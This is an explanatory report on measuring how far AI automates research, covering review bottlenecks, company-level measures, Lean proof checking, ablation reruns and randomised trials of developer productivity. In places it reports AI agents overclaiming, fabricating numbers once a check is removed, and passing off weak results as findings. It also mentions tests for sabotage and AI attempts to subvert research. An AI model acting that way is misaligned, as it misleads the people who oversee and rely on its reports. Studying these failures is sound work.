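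For example, if review took 30% of the time needed for a code change and AI made everything else 10 times as fast, the whole process would be only 2.7 times as fast. Even if everything else took no time, it would be at most 3.3 times as fast. A few hours recorded for verification can therefore matter more than many recorded for writing, because checking limits the overall speed once writing takes almost no time.

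Fortune (2026) reports a similar account from Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who said that review became the bottleneck once Claude Code had removed the one in writing code. He also said that one developer used Claude to rewrite a large piece of software in six days, and that this would have taken a team of engineers about a year. The six days are calendar time and the year is an estimate, so the comparison doesn't show how many hours people spent specifying, checking and repairing.

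According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year, and many pull requests were getting "skims rather than deep reads". The company responded by running a team of Claude reviewers on nearly every pull request. The share of pull requests that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and people still make the final decision to approve.

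The rise to 54% means that more code gets a detailed check, but the AI does most of the added checking. The figure doesn't measure how long the person who approves the change spends on it. A reviewer who reads the AI's comments instead of the code may spend five minutes on a change that would once have taken thirty, and whether that is efficient or careless depends on what the AI misses.

In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its consumer site. That is a real improvement, since all of those bugs had got past the company's existing checks. But the reviewer would have missed the rest, so a company that cut its human review hours because it had an AI reviewer could lose more than it gained.

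### Measures for a whole company

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures that would put figures like these into context:

| Source of data | Measures |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight would catch sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; the computing needed to reach a given performance |
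| Surveys | Staff views on how they use AI and how much it helps; the role of AI in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI output, by level of human review; attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
| The organisation | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how the company uses its computing power; the capital share of research spending; what AI systems may do without approval |

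Researcher time allocation is the measure closest to a count of human hours. Software would track what is on researchers' screens, and an AI system would sort it into categories. These would include ordinary research, such as designing experiments or writing code, as well as directing AI, reviewing its output and debugging it. The company would report the average and median share of time in each category and track them over time.

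Chan and colleagues regard a shift from ordinary research to work with AI as strong evidence of automation. They note that the tracking software doesn't measure how tiring work is, and an hour spent reviewing an AI's analysis may be more tiring than an hour spent writing one. The software also misses work done away from the computer, such as solving a problem while out walking. The shares can also shift because the company's priorities changed, and employees may object to the tracking.

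As automation advances, review time should rise at first because there is more AI output to check, then fall if the AI becomes reliable or if people give up checking. The measure of defects by level of review helps to distinguish these two reasons for a fall. If review hours fall and defects don't rise, the hours were probably unnecessary, but if defects do rise, the company is checking too little. The figures on reversed changes from He and colleagues provide a rough version of this test, though Chan and colleagues warn that a company may be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones.

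The capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes on computing:

capital share = computing costs for research / total research spending × 100

Total spending includes staff, computing and everything else. If machines take over work from people, spending should shift from salaries to computing. Counting only human hours leaves out the machine time, and saving one hour of human time may take a lot of it. At He and colleagues' company, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times, so each one cost over ten times as much in AI use.

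The capital share can rise for reasons unrelated to automation. Suppose a company spends $600 million of its $1 billion research budget on computing, a share of 60%. If it adds a $500 million training run, the share becomes 73%, even though every researcher works as before. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest combining the capital share with data on what the computing is for. A shift towards running AI agents inside the company would be better evidence of automation than a larger training run.

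Companies might understate automation if they feared government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations could check the companies' figures and that governments could collect the sensitive ones confidentially. They also point out that research could be almost entirely automated and still depend on one human activity, such as setting the overall direction. Automating that last activity might speed up progress greatly but barely change the measures.

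### Results that a machine can check

In mathematics, a machine can sometimes do nearly all of the verification. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows logically. Ding and colleagues describe such proof assistants as sound and deterministic, meaning that they don't accept invalid proofs and always give the same result for the same proof. Other AI research is much harder to check. Code was released for 83% of the 24 systems in their survey, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run were released for only 38%.

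Lean saves the hours a referee would spend following the argument line by line. It also saves almost all the human time spent on failed attempts, because it rejects them without anyone reading them. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 300 attempts works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If a person needed 10 hours to check each attempt, checking them would take up to 3,000 hours. With Lean, it takes computing time and one careful reading of the theorem.

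That reading is necessary because Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but can't check that the statement is what the mathematician meant. Knuth's problem, for example, asks for a division of all the arrows into three loops that each visit every point exactly once. Somebody formalising it might write that each of the three sets must have exactly one arrow into and one arrow out of every point. This sounds equivalent, but it allows a set to consist of many short loops. The weaker theorem has a trivial proof, in which each set contains all the arrows that raise the same number. Lean would accept that proof even though it doesn't solve Knuth's problem.

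Checking a statement takes much less time than checking a proof, but it requires an expert, who must read both the theorem and the definitions it relies on, because an error in a definition can make the theorem easier to prove or vacuous. The expert should also check that the assumptions don't contradict each other, since anything can be proved from a contradiction. Lean lets authors leave gaps in a proof or add their own axioms. Software can list these, but a person has to decide whether each added axiom is acceptable. An AI can write the formal statement and review it, but when the informal claim is ambiguous, as in the 0.37 example, only its author can say which version they meant.

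Choosing the problem, judging whether the theorem is interesting and explaining it to other mathematicians also still take human hours. A formal proof can be correct but almost unreadable, and a mathematician may spend a week working out why the theorem is true. That week should be counted if the intended result was an explanation, but not if it was only the theorem.

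## Removing human input and running the research again

The most direct way to find out whether the agent in the invented project would have found the winning combination without the third hint is an ablation, which here means removing the hint and running the project again. You can't tell this from logs and time sheets.

### How to run the ablation

1. List the human inputs, including those missing from the log, such as the scoring test.
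2. Define success before rerunning anything. For the invented project, it could be a saving of at least a fifth in computing within 40 attempts.
3. Rerun the project with all the human inputs in place.
4. Remove the inputs one at a time, then all together.
5. Put something comparable in the place of each removed input.
6. Repeat every version many times, and give the results to a scorer who doesn't know which version produced them.

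The third step is needed even though the project has already succeeded once. People mostly investigate projects after they succeed, when one that works 30% of the time looks the same as one that always works. The versions with inputs removed should therefore be compared with fresh reruns of the original project, not with the original run.

Rerunning the research with all the human input removed reveals the effect of inputs that can substitute for each other, which removing them one at a time would miss, but it doesn't show which input mattered.

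The fifth step is needed because a hint does more than convey its content. It also interrupts the agent, which may prompt it to reconsider. Different replacements for the third hint separate these effects (the success rates are invented):

| What the agent receives after attempt 34 | Success rate | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| The original hint | 80% | – |
| A message to carry on | 40% | Whether the content mattered |
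| A suggestion from a programmer who has never trained a language model | 50% | Whether it took expertise |
| A suggestion from another AI that has read the same summaries | 75% | Whether it took a person |

On these figures the hint was important and a novice couldn't have supplied it, but another AI nearly could.

Hints that refer to earlier work are hard to reuse in a fresh rerun, because the agent may not have had the two ideas that the third hint tells it to combine. One solution is to write the hint in advance as a rule, such as "after attempt 34, suggest combining the two best ideas that fell short". Another is to restore the agent's files and log as they stood after attempt 34, then run many continuations with the hint and many without. Each continuation needs only a few attempts instead of 40. However, every continuation starts from work that had already benefited from the first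 two hints, so the comparison measures only what the third hint added.

### How many reruns are enough

AI agents can succeed and fail on the same problem with the same instructions, so a single rerun proves very little. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates with and without the input, the number of reruns needed for each version is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 reflects two conventional choices, a 5% risk of seeing a difference that doesn't exist and a 20% risk of missing one that does. For success rates of 80% and 40%, the formula gives

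7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.16 = 19.6

or about 20 reruns of each version. A correction for small samples raises this to about 28.

Ten reruns with the hint and ten without it would not be enough. If the hint made no difference, a gap at least as large as 8 successes with it and 4 without it would occur by chance about 17% of the time. With 20 reruns of each, a gap at least as large as 16 successes to 8 would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

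Smaller effects need far more reruns. Telling an 80% success rate from 60% takes about 80 runs of each version, and telling 80% from 70% takes about 290. Most hints in a research log probably have effects of this size or smaller, so ablation works best for the few inputs that look decisive.

Removing the invented project's three hints one at a time, and then all together, requires five versions, counting the one with nothing removed. With 20 reruns of each version and up to 40 attempts per rerun, the test could take up to 4,000 attempts, compared with 40 for the original result.

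### Swapping one decision

A smaller test is to restart from a saved point and have a model make one decision in place of a person. Anthropic compared the next steps researchers took with the ones its models would have chosen. The model's choice was better in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Unless the cases were typical of the decisions researchers make, the results don't show that the models had drawn level with the researchers in November and overtaken them by April. Suppose a model beats the researcher 40% of the time when the researcher's step was sound and 90% of the time when it was a mistake. If one step in ten was a mistake, the model wins 45% of cases. If half of them were, the same model wins 65%. Picking cases because the researcher's choice turned out badly would therefore overstate how often the model beats the researcher. If Anthropic used the same cases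 on both dates, the 13-point rise is more informative than either percentage.

Choosing one good step is also easier than running a project. The model starts from a point the researcher's earlier decisions led to, and the test can't show whether it would have got there by itself.

### Seven degrees of human involvement

In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) varied human input across a whole research project. Their system takes a topic through 23 stages, from searching the literature to finishing a paper. They ran it on ten machine-learning topics under seven arrangements of human input, using scripted expert guidance instead of live participants. Each paper received a quality score from 1 to 10, and 5 or more counted as acceptance.

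| Arrangement | Where human input enters | Valid papers | Mean score of valid papers | Accepted, out of 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature, hypothesis and experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis, draft and final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| CoPilot | All six points in the previous two rows | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
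| Thorough | The boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | Every stage, mostly approvals | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

The paper calculates acceptance rates from valid papers only, which gives CoPilot 87.5% and Full-Auto 25%. The last column of the table counts a topic without a valid paper as a failure. This matters most for Post-Experiment, whose rate falls from 50% to 30%, the same as Pre-Experiment's.

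Early guidance made the research feasible. On one topic, it cut an experiment from 240 combinations of settings to 60 and specified suitable statistical tests. But early guidance alone raised the mean score by only 0.25, because a sensible design didn't stop the system from overclaiming later. Late guidance alone raised the mean score by 1.05 and produced some of the best individual papers, but it couldn't make up for evidence missing from the experiments. Early and late guidance together raised the mean score by 3.24. More than half of that gain therefore appeared only when both were present, like the interaction in the two-by-two example, although the averages cover slightly different sets of topics.

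On one topic, the system had to compare ways of choosing a model when there is little data. Without guidance, all eight methods in its experiment produced a bias of exactly zero, and it wrote a paper about them anyway. The paper passed an automatic check for invented numbers because the zeros were real measurements. In the guided run, scripted questions prompted the system to consider whether the methods gave different results at all and whether the slowest one fitted the time limit. The guided version reported real differences and scored 8, compared with 4 for the unguided version.

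Step-by-Step's poor result is harder to explain. Each arrangement received the same guidance at the stages it covered, and Step-by-Step covered all of them, so it should have received all the guidance CoPilot did. Liu and colleagues suggest that approvals at unimportant stages added noise. That is possible, but the result could also be bad luck, because each arrangement had only one run per topic. If the guidance made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 7 acceptances and 2 would still arise by chance about 7% of the time, though the comparison is somewhat more sensitive than this figure implies because every arrangement used the same ten topics. The differences among the middle arrangements are very weak evidence that any of them works better than another.

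It's also doubtful that the scoring was blind. In the topic described above, the scores came from the system's own final quality check, which is one of the six points where CoPilot adds guidance. The paper also gives two different counts of human interventions for CoPilot, 6 in its table and 19 in its text.

These problems would be cheap to fix. Each run costs about $3–15 in model use, so running each arrangement 20 times on one topic would cost at most about $2,100.

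### Leaving the agent only the question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed nearly all human input except the research question. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the central question of a paper that isn't yet public, and the paper's authors grade the result as if reviewing it for a conference. Using papers that aren't public keeps the agent from seeing the known answer.

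Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about whether people can measure and control a language model's personality by adjusting its weights, the numbers set during training. The other was about a detector that raises an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. The detector has no access to the correct answers.

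The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had a computer with web access, graphics processors for experiments, $3,000 for model use and five days. People stepped in three times: to patch a bug in the agent software, to extend the deadline by 24 hours, and to ask for a more readable rewrite of the finished papers.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of hours of experiments on rented processors. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the original authors had started with. But the authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the detector paper 1 ("Strong Reject"). Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, objected that the agent had tested a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Kirgis and colleagues sorted the failures into five types:

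- Judging what was good enough to publish. The agents tested ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.
- Responding to criticism. A reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.
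- Abandoning a dead end. The detector agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed course after that, though it had more than 100 hours left.
- Using time and money. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline.
- Following instructions. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both papers broke the conference's page limit, which is enough for rejection without review.

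The researchers then reran the detector project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's agent software, Codex. Like the first agents, the new agent ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It did find a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the first agents had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. The similar outcome makes it less likely that the first agent software was to blame.

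All three main runs failed, but three runs are a small sample. An agent that succeeded 30% of the time would fail three times in a row about a third of the time. The reviews are stronger evidence than the count, because neither paper came close to acceptance. But the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The core team also discloses that it considers imminent, runaway self-improvement unlikely. It published the reviews, and the detailed logs for one of the two papers, so that others can check its interpretation.

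Before the experiment, twelve collaborators predicted the outcome. Their median estimate of the chance of a weak accept or better was 30%, and nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. That didn't happen, so the predictions were too pessimistic about engineering.

The study shows that the agents needed something from people, but not what they needed, because no version of the experiment restored human guidance. According to the logs, the agents' own reviewers had already found many of the faults, so perhaps the only thing missing at hour 14 was someone to say "drop this and start again". Researchers could test this by restoring the project to that point and running it 20 times with the message and 20 times without. At the full budget, each set of 20 runs could cost up to $60,000.

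### How much the question gives away

An agent that gets only the question still gets some human help. The questions in the two papers were meant to avoid hinting at promising paths, but they included several paragraphs of context. The personality question specified changes to the model's weights and listed three things the agent should produce. The detector question listed features of this type of model that a detector could exploit, and required the contribution to rest on them. That guidance may have done more harm than good. Nguyen noted in his review that, in his experience, the internal signals the agent tried don't work. A vaguer question might have left the agent freer to look elsewhere.

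Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, measured the effect of the question's wording. They took 152 papers that reviewers had selected for oral presentation at ICLR 2026, another leading conference, and split each into three tasks, giving 456 research trajectories:

| Task | What the AI received | Similarity to the human version (0 to 1) |
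|---|---|---|
| Propose an idea | Summaries of the papers the authors had cited, and a broad direction such as "LLM Reasoning" | 0.29 |
| Design the experiments | The authors' idea | 0.36 |
| Write the paper | The authors' idea, plan and findings | 0.65 |

The scores come from checklists. A model turned each human idea, plan or paper into specific questions, such as whether a plan tests a particular component, and people revised the questions. A second model then marked each item as present, partly present or absent in the AI's version. On 20 examples, the scores correlated at 0.64 to 0.70 with the average judgement of three experts, but the researchers had chosen the scoring weights to maximise that correlation.

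The idea score of 0.29 is for only the best idea for each paper, chosen afterward using the checklist itself. The average over all the ideas was 0.15. Even in the best ideas, only 12% of the checklist items for the human method were fully present, compared with 42% of those for the human problem. In 78% of cases, the AI's idea mainly combined elements of the papers it had received.

The researchers then narrowed the direction in four steps, from a broad field to a specific topic, without stating the problem or the method. The similarity score rose at every step. So "the AI came up with the idea" can describe different contributions, depending on whether somebody asked it about reasoning in general or about a narrow topic they already suspected was fruitful. An ablation should therefore test several versions of the question. In the invented project, the researchers could ask for the same score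 with less computing, or more vaguely for "something useful about training", and compare the success rates to see how much their choice of goal contributed.

Results also vary with the type of research. On groups of 20 papers each, the ideas scored 0.49 for empirical analysis, 0.32 for new methods and 0.18 for new benchmarks. An ablation on one type of project may be a poor guide to another.

The question can give agents even more information when it comes with a score to maximise. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the Anthropic experiment in which agents beat human researchers at training a strong model under a weak supervisor. Unlike in Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents could get a score from a program after each experiment. People had also given them starting directions. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the choice of directions "the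 only meaningful role a human played" in the work in his newsletter Import AI (2026). An ablation that removed only the messages sent during the project would leave the directions, the problem and the score in place, so it would make the agents look more independent than they were.

In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents propose both the training methods and the data for reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception and excessive flattery. The strongest methods reduced these behaviours significantly. The agents made more of the decisions here, but somebody had already built public benchmarks that measured each behaviour.

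### A different route to a good result

Similarity to human work is a poor measure of quality. If an agent had a better idea than the original authors, Si and colleagues would give it a low score, because it would match few of the checklist items. Their results measure how often AI makes the same choices as people, which is useful for judging whether it could have reproduced a particular paper.

The same problem affects reruns of a single project. Suppose that without the third hint the agent never finds the combination, but in half of the reruns it saves just as much computing by a different method. A scorer looking for the combination would record a success rate of zero, while one measuring the computing saved would record 50%. The hint was essential to finding the combination, which matters for deciding who discovered it, but much less important to saving computing, which matters more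 for judging whether the AI needs people. The definition of success in the second step of the procedure has to specify which of these the test measures.

### Rerunning with a newer model

Developers update and withdraw models, so the system that produced a result may no longer be available when somebody wants to rerun the project. Rerunning it with a newer system shows what AI can do without people now, which may differ from what the original could do. The model's settings also matter. In Kirgis and colleagues' trial runs, the same model wrote much worse papers and only skimmed the literature when its extended reasoning was switched off.

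Newer models are also more likely to have seen the published result in training. For this reason, Si and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for their main experiments and blocked internet access, so their scores come from a model well behind the best available. Two other models with early enough training cut-offs gave similar averages on a subset of the tasks. There is no good way to avoid this trade-off for published work, but a project that has kept its result private can safely use the latest model.

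Findings such as "the agent needed the third hint" go out of date, so they should be reported with the model, software, budget and date. If a later model succeeds without the hint, that doesn't mean the researchers contributed less at the time.

### Removing a check

Ablation is worst at measuring what verification contributes. If somebody removes the two-day check from the invented project and reruns it, the agent still produces attempt 40, with the same code and the same saving. The success rate doesn't change, so the check appears to have contributed nothing, even though without it nobody knows whether the saving is real.

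Removing a check can make the success rate look better. Liu and colleagues ran their system without human guidance and switched off the automatic step that compares the numbers in a paper with the recorded measurements. Accepted papers rose from 3 out of 10 to 5 out of 10. People then audited those five and found that three contained numbers that weren't in any measurement record.

To measure what the researchers' check contributes, an independent scorer has to verify every claimed success, including those from reruns without the check. Suppose the agent claims a saving in 18 of 20 reruns and the scorer confirms 12. The success rate is 60% with or without the researchers' check, but without it a third of the claims are false. The check's contribution is catching those false claims. Measuring it takes two days of expert work for each claim, or 36 days for all 18.

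## Randomised trials of research with and without AI

Rerunning a project without its human input shows what the AI can do by itself. The researchers in the invented project can't find out what they would have done without the AI by redoing the work themselves, because they already know the answer. The best substitute is to give similar problems to similar people and choose at random who may use AI. Comparing the two groups then gives the uplift, the difference AI access makes to people's output or speed.

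### Why chance has to decide

People use AI where they expect it to help, so their ordinary records don't reliably show how much it helped. Suppose a researcher has ten chores that take an hour each and ten problems that take eight hours each, and uses AI only for the chores, where it makes no difference. The tasks done with AI took one hour each and the others took eight, so AI appears to have made the work eight times as fast. If a coin flip had decided whether to use AI for each task, each group would have had about five chores and five problems, and most of the difference would have disappeared. Randomising also evens out unrecorded differences, such as which tasks the researcher did when tired.

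A trial gives an average, like any success rate, so it couldn't prove that the two researchers in the invented project needed their agent.

### People, teams or tasks

The simplest design randomises people. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), researchers recruited 95 freelance programmers in 2022 and gave half of them GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Everyone did the same task, which makes speed easy to compare. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programmers with Copilot were 56% faster, but that the task, writing a very basic web server, is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of the AI's training data. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) gave 96 Google engineers a more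 realistic task and found that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

Randomising people can give misleading results in small trials, because people differ so much. Suppose two programmers need two hours for a task and two others need six, and a trial randomly splits them into two pairs and gives one pair AI. One time in three, both fast programmers end up in the same pair. An AI that had no effect would then seem to make people three times as fast or as slow.

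Randomising tasks avoids this, because each person does some tasks with AI and some without, and so acts as their own comparison. But people know which tasks allow AI, and may avoid the ones that don't. Randomising teams suits work that people do together, though it needs many more participants for each data point.

The rules on tools also affect what a trial measures. On some tasks, Becker and colleagues let developers use any AI tools they liked, or none, so their trial measures the effect of access to AI, not the effect of using it. On the other tasks they banned generative AI but allowed search engines, which sometimes use AI internally. If search engines give people in the comparison group a good deal of AI help, the measured uplift will be too small.

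### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues ran their trial for METR with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks. The developers worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and had contributed to them for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour. For each task, the trial had four steps:

1. The developer chose a real piece of work on the project, such as fixing a bug, that would take at most about two hours.
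2. The developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and reported the time spent before and after a colleague's review.

The order matters. If the outcome were the number of code changes, a developer with AI could seem more productive by splitting one change into three. Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, the measure was simply the change in time for a fixed piece of work:

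S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A negative S means that AI saves time. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, economists predicted 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. But S was +19%, so a task that would take two hours without AI took about 2 hours 23 minutes when the developer could use it. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was +2% to +39%. The slowdown could therefore have been tiny, but a large time saving doesn't fit the data.

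After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. They were off by nearly 40 percentage points, and that error is more important than the slowdown itself. Because the trial used times the developers had reported themselves, they probably misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI, rather than how long they had worked. People have to make the same estimate when they answer a survey on AI and productivity.

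The slowdown result is now dated, since the developers mostly used models from early 2025. Only 44% had previously used Cursor, the AI code editor most of them worked in. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left the AI less to contribute. The researchers examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed. They warn against applying the result to other settings or later models.

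### When people refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks, and METR (2026) published the results with a warning that they were unreliable. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include no effect.

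The main problem was which developers took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join told METR they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided any task that might take 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand, in case it was randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people pickier.

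An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks, each of which takes 4 hours by hand:

| Kind of task | Number | Hours each by hand | Hours each with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Well suited to AI | 4 | 4 | 1 |

All ten tasks take 40 hours by hand and 25.6 with AI, a saving of 36%. If the developer keeps the four tasks that suit AI out of the trial, it compares 24 hours with 21.6, and the measured saving falls to 10%. If the developer keeps out two of the four, the measured saving is 26%.

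The randomisation here is sound, and no statistical test on the remaining tasks would detect the problem. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be an estimate of the wrong quantity.

Dropping tasks after the coin flip causes a different bias, because it makes the two groups of tasks unequal. Suppose that half of the tasks are easy (2 hours by hand, 1.6 with AI) and half are hard (6 by hand, 4 with AI). AI cuts the average from 4 hours to 2.8, a saving of 30%. If the developers abandon every hard task they were assigned to do by hand, the average without AI falls to 2 hours, and AI appears to make the work take 40% longer. METR reports that some developers were less likely to finish tasks without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Adjusting for each task's forecast difficulty, as Becker and colleagues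 did in the first trial, reduces this bias if the forecasts are good.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true time saving. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the blogger TFD tried to estimate how much larger the true saving could be. AI made tasks 6% faster across the whole sample, 12% faster where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and 25% faster for the developer who gained most. TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing from the sample and that they resembled the ones with the largest gains, which gave a speedup of about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large figure and doesn't claim to have corrected the selection bias.

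That exercise is useful but can't rule out a much larger effect, because the missing tasks may be unlike any that developers submitted. Nobody in the sample was ten times as fast with AI, but a missing task could have taken 2 hours instead of 20. An easy safeguard would be to have participants list every task they hold back, with both forecasts. The forecasts would be biased, but the researchers would know how many tasks were missing and how large they were.

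The problem seems to have got worse since. In July 2026 Kwa (2026), writing for METR, said that developers' preference for using AI had ruled out a randomised trial to measure its effect. METR has considered several alternatives. Shorter, more intense trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept random assignment. Giving everyone the same task would stop them from choosing which tasks to bring, but would make the trial less realistic. Randomising developers instead of tasks would also reduce the effect of that choice, but even more people might refuse to join if they risked losing AI for the whole trial.

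### People alone, people assisted, AI leading

A trial that compares people working with and without AI can measure what the AI adds, but measuring what the people add requires a third condition, in which the AI leads and people do as little as possible. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026, accepted by PNAS) reports a trial with all three conditions on checking published research.

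The organisers held seven one-day events in 2024, including a pilot. They randomly put 288 researchers into 103 teams, mostly of three, and randomly assigned each team to one of the three conditions. Each team received a paper from a leading social science journal, with its data and code. Teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors, and suggest and carry out two robustness checks, extra analyses that test whether a finding holds up.

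- Human-only teams could not use any AI.
- AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked.
- AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT. They couldn't read the paper or look at the data or code, but they could upload files, write prompts and run the code that ChatGPT gave them.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
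| Average minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors (ones that could affect the paper's claims) as the AI-assisted teams. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the small differences in reproduction rate and speed could easily be.

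The 54-point gap in reproduction between the AI-assisted and AI-led teams measures what people contributed by reading the material themselves, judging ChatGPT's answers and taking over when it failed. It doesn't include handling files and typing prompts, which people did in both groups. The AI-led teams were trusted not to read the material themselves, and if any did, the measured gap is smaller than the true one.

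These success rates can fill in the two-by-two table used earlier to divide credit between people and AI, if "AI-led" stands in for the AI alone and the rate for neither party is zero. The success rate was 94% without the AI and 91% with it, so the AI added nothing measurable to the people's work. The AI's Shapley value is still 17 of the 91 points, a real example of the undeserved credit described earlier.

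Reproduction success was also a poor measure of how much AI helped. Members of the lead team had already reproduced the selected results with only minimal changes, such as correcting file paths. Nearly all human-only teams succeeded, which left AI little room to raise the success rate. Teams had much more room to improve at finding major errors, and AI-assisted teams did worse at this than human-only teams.

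It isn't clear why the AI-assisted teams did worse. They could have ignored ChatGPT, so having it must have changed how they spent their time or how carefully they read. Part of the explanation may be that ChatGPT could run Python but not Stata, a statistics program, and the human-only teams working in Stata found the most major errors. In later focus groups, AI-assisted participants said that AI had sped things up, although their teams had been no faster, which is the same mistake METR's developers made.

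The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the 37% doesn't show what AI can do in late 2026. Brodeur and colleagues call it a lower bound even for its time, since the teams wrote their own prompts after an hour's training and used a general-purpose chatbot. The design is worth repeating with current agents, and a one-day event may be one of the few settings where researchers will still agree to work without AI.

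### From lines of code to releases

A trial can pick the wrong outcome even if everyone follows the rules. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured several outcomes for the same people, more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task by themselves. After a developer had adopted all three, the estimated changes were:

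| Outcome | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The 180% rise in coding activity that people quote from this work is a rise in commits. Releases rose by 30%. The researchers also found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months. The apps may be poor, or users may take time to find them.

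The study by Demirer and colleagues is not a randomised trial, because the developers chose when to adopt the tools. A developer might start using an agent as a busy project begins, and the extra work would be wrongly attributed to the agent. To limit this, Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption. As a check, the researchers also applied the same method to tools without AI. These steps make the estimates more believable, but not as secure as random assignment would.

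The researchers attribute the shrinking effect to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes, and 0.25 is close to that.

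Counting releases is also imperfect, since a release may contain more features than it used to, but it is closer to what most people mean by a result. In AI research, the equivalent of lines of code would be the number of experiments run, and the equivalent of a release would be a finding that other people confirm and use. A trial of the invented project's agent could easily show ten times as many attempts but a much smaller rise in confirmed savings.

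### Work that would not have been done otherwise

Comparing time with and without AI assumes that people would do the same tasks either way, which Anthropic's staff said they don't. In a note on this problem, METR (2026) distinguishes three measures of uplift:

- Uplift on old tasks is how much less time people need for the tasks they did before AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their current tasks would take without AI.
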